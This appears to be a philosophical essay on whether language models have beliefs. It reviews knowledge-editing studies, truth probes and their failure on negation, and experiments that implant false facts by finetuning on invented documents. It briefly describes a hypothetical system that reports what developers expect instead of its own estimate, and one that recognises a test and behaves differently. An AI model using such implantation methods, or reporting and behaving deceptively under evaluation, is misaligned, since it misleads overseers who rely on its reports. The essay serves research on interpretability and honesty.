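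Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, a common factor must connect related inputs to their outputs, and those inputs must share some property that activates the factor. He thought distributed networks would fail the last condition, again because of Smolensky's coffee example. Budding replies that the patterns for related inputs need only be close together, not identical. Language models place words with similar meanings near one another, which could be enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism. Her main evidence for such a mechanism is that ROME edits carry over to reworded questions and mostly don't affect answers about other subjects.

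This requires less than propositional modularity does. The common factor doesn't need a meaning of its own, can extend over several layers, and doesn't have to resemble the corresponding factor in another network. It also doesn't have to contribute to inferences about other topics, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel did. In the landmark example, the Eiffel Tower's key and the two weights could be a common factor for questions about the tower, even though the same weights are also used for the other landmarks. Budding's test is stricter, because it also requires the factor to play no part in unrelated answers. She accepts that the results for ROME don't meet this requirement.

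The evidence from ROME is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, ROME writes a new association into the model. If this changes the answers to many questions, the model has a route through which one change can affect them all, but the original fact may not have used that route. Budding herself notes that the 2023 results on location make it doubtful that tracing finds the common factors. Second, the reworded questions kept the subject's name the same, so a mere association between that name and a word would pass the test. The failures with "not" suggest that edits often create only such an association. AlphaEdit's perfect score on questions that used another name for the subject is better evidence, though it comes from only 100 edits.

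Even if models have tacit knowledge, it may not amount to belief. A speaker can follow a rule of grammar without being able to state it or use it for anything except speaking, whereas beliefs can be used for many purposes. Budding mentions this difference and leaves open whether tacit knowledge supports any stronger claim about what models know.

### Beliefs in a text file

Developers can also give a model new information as text. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), weight edits carried over to fewer than half of the implied facts in the original RippleEdits study, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Some systems store such text permanently. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Its main example is a group of agents from 2023 in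 a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its observations in English. The program selected relevant sentences and passed them to the model, which planned the agent's next actions. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these sentences meet Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires, because they can be true or false and have causal powers, and because everyday generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of the agent. They say that such agents' language of thought is English.

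These sentences also have the separateness that Network A lacked. Suppose Clouseau were an agent whose file had one line about the closed hotel and another about the cancelled train. We could delete either line without changing the other. We could also check which lines the program had passed to the model before the agent concluded that the butler was lying. If it had passed both, we could run the agent again without one of them.

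But a line in the file has no effect until the model reads it, and the model's response depends on the same weights it uses for everything else. Anand's experiment shows that changes to those weights can alter which documents a model relies on. Most of what an agent seems to know, such as that parties need guests, is in the weights, not the file. So an agent with a text file has some separate, readable records, but the knowledge needed to use them is still distributed across the weights.

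Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition to avoid attributing beliefs to puppets. They suggest that a system has mental states only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette may behave in complicated ways, but it fails this condition because the explanation of each movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about it. Smallville's programmers gave the agent its goal but didn't plan its conversations, so they are not its puppeteers. It is harder to say whether the language model is one. If the model is part of the agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest when they compare it to a cerebral cortex, then it is not a separate puppeteer. But if it is more like a novelist working out what a character would do, and has its own thoughts about the character, the agent might fail the condition.

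A separate problem is that, on the common view, an English sentence in a file has derived content, like the printed sentence about Napoleon. A shopping list can also be discrete, readable and causally active, but we wouldn't usually say it believes we need milk.

The way an agent uses a sentence might give the sentence a second kind of content, in addition to its English meaning. Suppose an agent's model learned from texts in which the meanings of "left" and "right" were swapped. The agent sees a door on its right and writes "the door is on the left". Later it reads this line, turns right and goes through the door. The sentence is false in English, but accurate if its content depends on how the agent produces and uses it. In ordinary agents, the two kinds of content match because the model learned from ordinary English.

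Content of the second kind doesn't depend on a human reader, so it could be original. It wouldn't be intrinsic in the strict sense, because it depends on where the door is and on what the agent's actions achieve. The sentence also has this content only as part of a system that includes the model. Someone who denies that anything in the model has original content will therefore say the file's meaning is only borrowed. Borrowed meaning would rule out belief only if beliefs need original content, which Dennett, for one, denies.

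## When a network's state may be called a belief

Researchers have trained a language model to give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model also uses the false figure in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. Philosophers disagree about whether this behavior is enough for belief, or whether something inside the model must also have the right content.

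### Three accounts of belief

On the representationalist account, as *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes it, a belief is an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can have effects, and functions in the system as beliefs do. So the model believes the claim about cakes only if one of its states has that content and the model treats it as a fact, rather than as a goal or a supposition.

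Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief, on which believing something means fitting a pattern of behaviour and response. A baker who believes that cakes bake at 450°F tends to set the oven to 450°F, to feel surprised by a recipe that gives 350°F, and to correct an apprentice who follows that recipe. Someone who fits only part of the pattern is somewhere between believing and not believing. A language model may have no feelings of surprise, but Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief\*", that avoids questions about consciousness.

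Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett hold, roughly, that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of it as a rational agent attributes to it. Suppose a baker sets the oven to 450°F and burns the cake. Perhaps the baker wanted a good cake and was wrong about the temperature, or knew the right temperature and wanted to ruin the cake. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. An interpreter therefore needs some standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances.

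Interpretationists also disagree about what counts as evidence for what someone believes. Davidson's interpreter uses only behaviour. Lewis imagined working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him.

A mismatch between meaning and mechanism threatens representationalism more directly than other views of belief. Propositional modularity requires each belief to be a separate item with its own causal role. By that standard, a network that stores all its facts across the same weights has no beliefs. A representationalist who requires less could count a direction in activation space as a belief, but only if it had the right content and effects.

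The other two accounts don't require a match, though a mismatch can be indirectly relevant. After researchers edited a model's record of Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model often gave the new answer even when the prompt contained "not". A dispositionalist could deny that the model has a full belief about Darrieux because its answers conflict, whatever the cause. Lewis's interpreter could also consider the mechanism. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in an enormous table. Someone who knew only the machine's side of a conversation might attribute beliefs to it, but could refuse to after learning about the table.

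### Four standards for an inner state

The usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on language models. To learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number inside it, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking there for a representation of truth, meaning a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses in producing text.

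They set four standards, which a candidate can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | A possible test | Result that counts against the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Read it for settled facts the model should know | It marks many of them as false |
| Coherence | Read it for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" | It marks one as true and the other as false |
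| Uniformity | Find it with sentences about cities, then read it for sentences about numbers | It works only for cities |
| Use | Switch "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, then ask what to take out in the rain | The advice never changes |

The standard of accuracy allows a model to have false beliefs. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers starts with their remarks about the rain, not with their views on monetary policy. Similarly, researchers would first find a representation that works on easy facts, then use it to look for the model's mistakes.

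However, most people believe easy facts, so a probe tested on them might detect popularity instead of truth. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the network's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is still too weak by itself, because the claims that are true in a well-plotted novel also fit together.

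Use is hard to test because a belief's effect depends on what else is happening in the system. A liar, for example, benefits from accurate beliefs as much as an honest person does but says different things.

Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a representation that changed from topic to topic would be hard for us to find. They accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, and they say that better methods could reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss. Uniformity is a reasonable standard for measuring belief, but whether a model has beliefs doesn't depend on how good researchers' probes are.

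### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes were very accurate, but the data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences.

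A layer with two units shows how such a probe can go wrong. The first unit is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 if the sentence would be true without the word "not", and −1 otherwise. The units always agree on sentences without "not", so training on those sentences can't distinguish between them. Suppose the probe gives the units weights of 1 and 2, and calls a sentence true if the weighted sum is above zero. It will then be right about every sentence without "not", but wrong whenever "not" reverses a sentence's truth value.

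| Sentence | First unit | Second unit | Total | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 3 | true |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −3 | false |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | −1 | false (wrong) |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 1 | true (wrong) |

The probe classifies every sentence without "not" correctly and every sentence with it incorrectly, although the layer encodes perfectly whether each sentence is true. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 would classify all four correctly.

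Later research suggests that real models have something similar. Friedman and Duede report that Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Friedman and Duede think this could count against calling the states beliefs, since it would be odd for a mind to have a direction for truth that it seldom used. But the second direction may be a step in the calculation. To judge "Rome is not the capital of France", a model could first work out whether Rome is the capital and then reverse the answer.

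Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) ran the most recent test of all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, and their results were more favourable. They applied linear probes to whole layers and to single attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, and training the probes on varied data produced directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They conclude that the models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief by a fairly simple role.

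These results resolve much of the original worry about negation and changes of topic. By themselves, they don't show that a direction represents what the model believes rather than what most people believe, because a direction for popular opinion could also do well on all four standards. Testing probes on popular mistakes would help to distinguish the two, but only where the model itself gives the right answer. If the model shares the mistake, a probe for the model's beliefs and a probe for public opinion should both read "true".

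Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs must be over time. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns a fact should now give a belief the probability they previously gave it on the assumption that the fact was true. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues that tracked models' views through longer interactions. In one case, the researchers asked a model whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed whether it chose disposable or reusable utensils. The model then debated the issue or read about it, and the researchers repeated both tests. Both stated views and choices shifted significantly, even when the reading was not meant to persuade.

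A shift like this doesn't show that the model had no belief, since people also change their minds after reading. A shift out of proportion to the evidence would count against belief, for example if irrelevant pages had as much effect as good arguments. The experiment tracked words and choices, so it doesn't show whether a truth direction inside the models also moved.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

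Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false facts and measured how closely these resembled ordinary knowledge once implanted. They implanted 24 facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and some contradicted events the data covered. Others were technical errors, either subtle (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or obvious (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

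They compared three methods. The first was to state the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second was AlphaEdit, the editing method that did well with alternative names in the last section. The third, called synthetic document finetuning, was to train the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

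Their tests covered three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? For the cake example, they asked it to write oven software, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the fact when told that its training included something false, when asked to find errors in a text, or during a four-turn debate with another model?
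- **Internal representation.** Does a probe for truth, trained on 200 unrelated true and false statements, classify the fact as true?

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompting worked well on the tests of generality, but the models often stopped stating the fact when challenged. Models trained on documents usually passed both kinds of test, except with the most obvious falsehoods. With six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B by this training, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens (several hundred words) had no consistent effect on whether the model gave the true answer. In one case its reasoning covered both baking temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

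Training on obvious falsehoods produced something like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. A model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist can describe this behaviour without deciding what the model really believes, but a representationalist has to explain which internal state counts as the belief, or allow that different states control the two tasks.

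The probes classified most of the prompted facts as true, even though the models often abandoned those facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 true facts without implanting them. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact.

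The stricter probe could pick out most of the false facts. Among those the researchers had implanted with documents, it missed every one about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. So a linear probe, at least, couldn't tell the most plausible falsehoods from truths. When the probe did pick out a false fact, that doesn't necessarily mean that the network disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Including true facts implanted in the same way made this less likely but didn't rule it out.

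In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger reported a way to avoid retraining a model for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put a new fact in the tag and asked about it. A response counted towards the "belief rate" only if it followed the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

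| Model | Belief rate for new facts on simple questions |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.09 |
| Trained on 100 facts | 0.65 |
| Trained on 10,000 facts | 0.86 |

The new beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from training on a single fact. In one test, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, and the researchers counted only conversations in which the model held to the fact throughout.

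Sutradhar and Roger define "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. They looked for hidden doubts with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would tend to produce. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt and processed text that treated the fact as true, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly. In the trained model, these words appeared no more than they did for true facts.

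This is good evidence that the trained model wasn't just giving answers that fit the false claim while representing it as false. But the researchers had chosen the training settings so that the model followed the claim only when the tag was present. It would be strange for a person to believe that New York was the capital of Canada only while a certain card lay on the desk. We could say that their belief changed each time the card was placed or removed, or that they never had a stable belief.

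### A log of beliefs and goals

Measuring one implanted fact at a time falls far short of showing what a system believes. Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes to whole propositions, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of those attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

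A system may have infinitely many stored beliefs, so Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most important attitudes. A fuller log could include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

To fill in the log, Chalmers would start as Lewis did with Karl, but from computational facts, including the network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. He would determine what a state represents from both the information it carries and how the system uses it. He thinks information works better for perception and use for abstract ideas such as democracy.

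How a system uses a state also helps distinguish beliefs from goals. Suppose a kitchen robot has a state whose content is that the oven is at 450°F. If the state is a goal and the oven is cooler, the robot should turn up the dial. If the state is a belief and the robot wants the oven at 450°F, it should leave the dial alone.

Current methods supply only parts of such a log. Researchers have to train an ordinary probe separately for each proposition, using examples whose truth they already know. In 2024 Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt partly overcame this by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together the probes can extract propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive but still far from a method that could discover an unexpected thought.

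Sparse autoencoders produce open-ended lists, but mostly of concepts rather than propositions. A model's written reasoning consists of sentences, but it is often wrong or incomplete about what led to the answer.

Chalmers thinks a network can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture isn't built around them, so his view doesn't require separate inner sentences. He also thinks that describing those attitudes can reveal reasons and patterns that a list of calculations would leave out. If propositional attitudes don't match up with the network's individual units, a log of them would therefore be harder to produce, but there could still be attitudes to record.

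### Whether behaviour must come first

Friedman and Duede think internal methods are too fragile to rely on this heavily. Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from similar mental states, such as acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent, and reason from that, without believing it. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what we accept can depend on our practical aims. A probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" would have trouble telling belief from acceptance.

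Friedman and Duede would first study behaviour across many situations, treating a language model as a participant in conversation. Researchers could vary its training and standing instructions, the wording of requests, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation it can see. The best tests would be severe ones, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. Friedman and Duede borrow from neuroscience the example that nobody could discover flight by studying only an ostrich feather. We have to observe birds flying before we can ask what feathers contribute.

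Slocum and colleagues' results on prompting support critics of internal methods. The standard probes classified most prompted facts as true, and arguments and challenges were needed to show how weakly the models held them. But defenders of internal methods can reply that the stricter probes in the same research could usually separate prompted falsehoods from truths, and that the Jacobian lens later revealed signs of disbelief in a model given a false fact. Researchers can therefore use behavioural evidence to improve probes, as they did after the failure with negation.

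Behavioural tests are limited when the testers don't know the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Nobody measures sunshine directly, so the developers judge the system's answers about sunshine from the same readings. An honest system would report its own best estimate, but another might report whatever the developers would conclude. If the developers' conclusions are always correct during training, both systems get the same rewards.

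The difference could appear later if an instrument jammed and only the system detected it. The honest system would correct for the fault, while the other would give the answer the developers expected, which they would mark as correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is accurate. Their theorem concerns training, but anyone who judges a system's beliefs by its answers alone faces a similar problem.

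Friedman and Duede could reply that researchers should jam an instrument themselves and check the system's output. This is a good test when researchers can arrange it, though a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently. Friedman and Duede also don't reject internal methods altogether. They think many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, can be answered without deciding whether it has beliefs. For example, one of Duede's earlier studies found that fabricated answers tend to be more story-like, so users can check story-like answers more carefully without knowing what the model believes.

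That is a sensible way to decide which answers to check, but it does not settle the philosophical question. Representationalists treat behaviour as evidence of an internal state, and that evidence can mislead. Dispositionalists hold that the belief is the full pattern of behaviour and response, though any test samples only part of it.

### Representations without settled dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models underlying chatbots have internal representations and whether the chatbots have stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of the two.

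"Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" argues that language models meet five conditions for having representations: their states carry information, affect their behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. One of its examples is a model trained on lists of Othello moves. The model was never shown a board, but probes could identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

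Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about action. A chatbot mostly produces text, and it is unclear whether its outputs are stable enough for us to explain them best as the pursuit of goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. A chatbot that cooperates in a game may want a high score, or it may be continuing the text as a cooperative player would. We could test this by changing the story and the names of the moves while keeping the payoffs the same. If the chatbot's choices follow the payoffs, a goal explains them better than imitation of cooperative players does. If they follow the wording, the model may still represent the game accurately, but we would have little reason to say that it was acting on beliefs about how to win.
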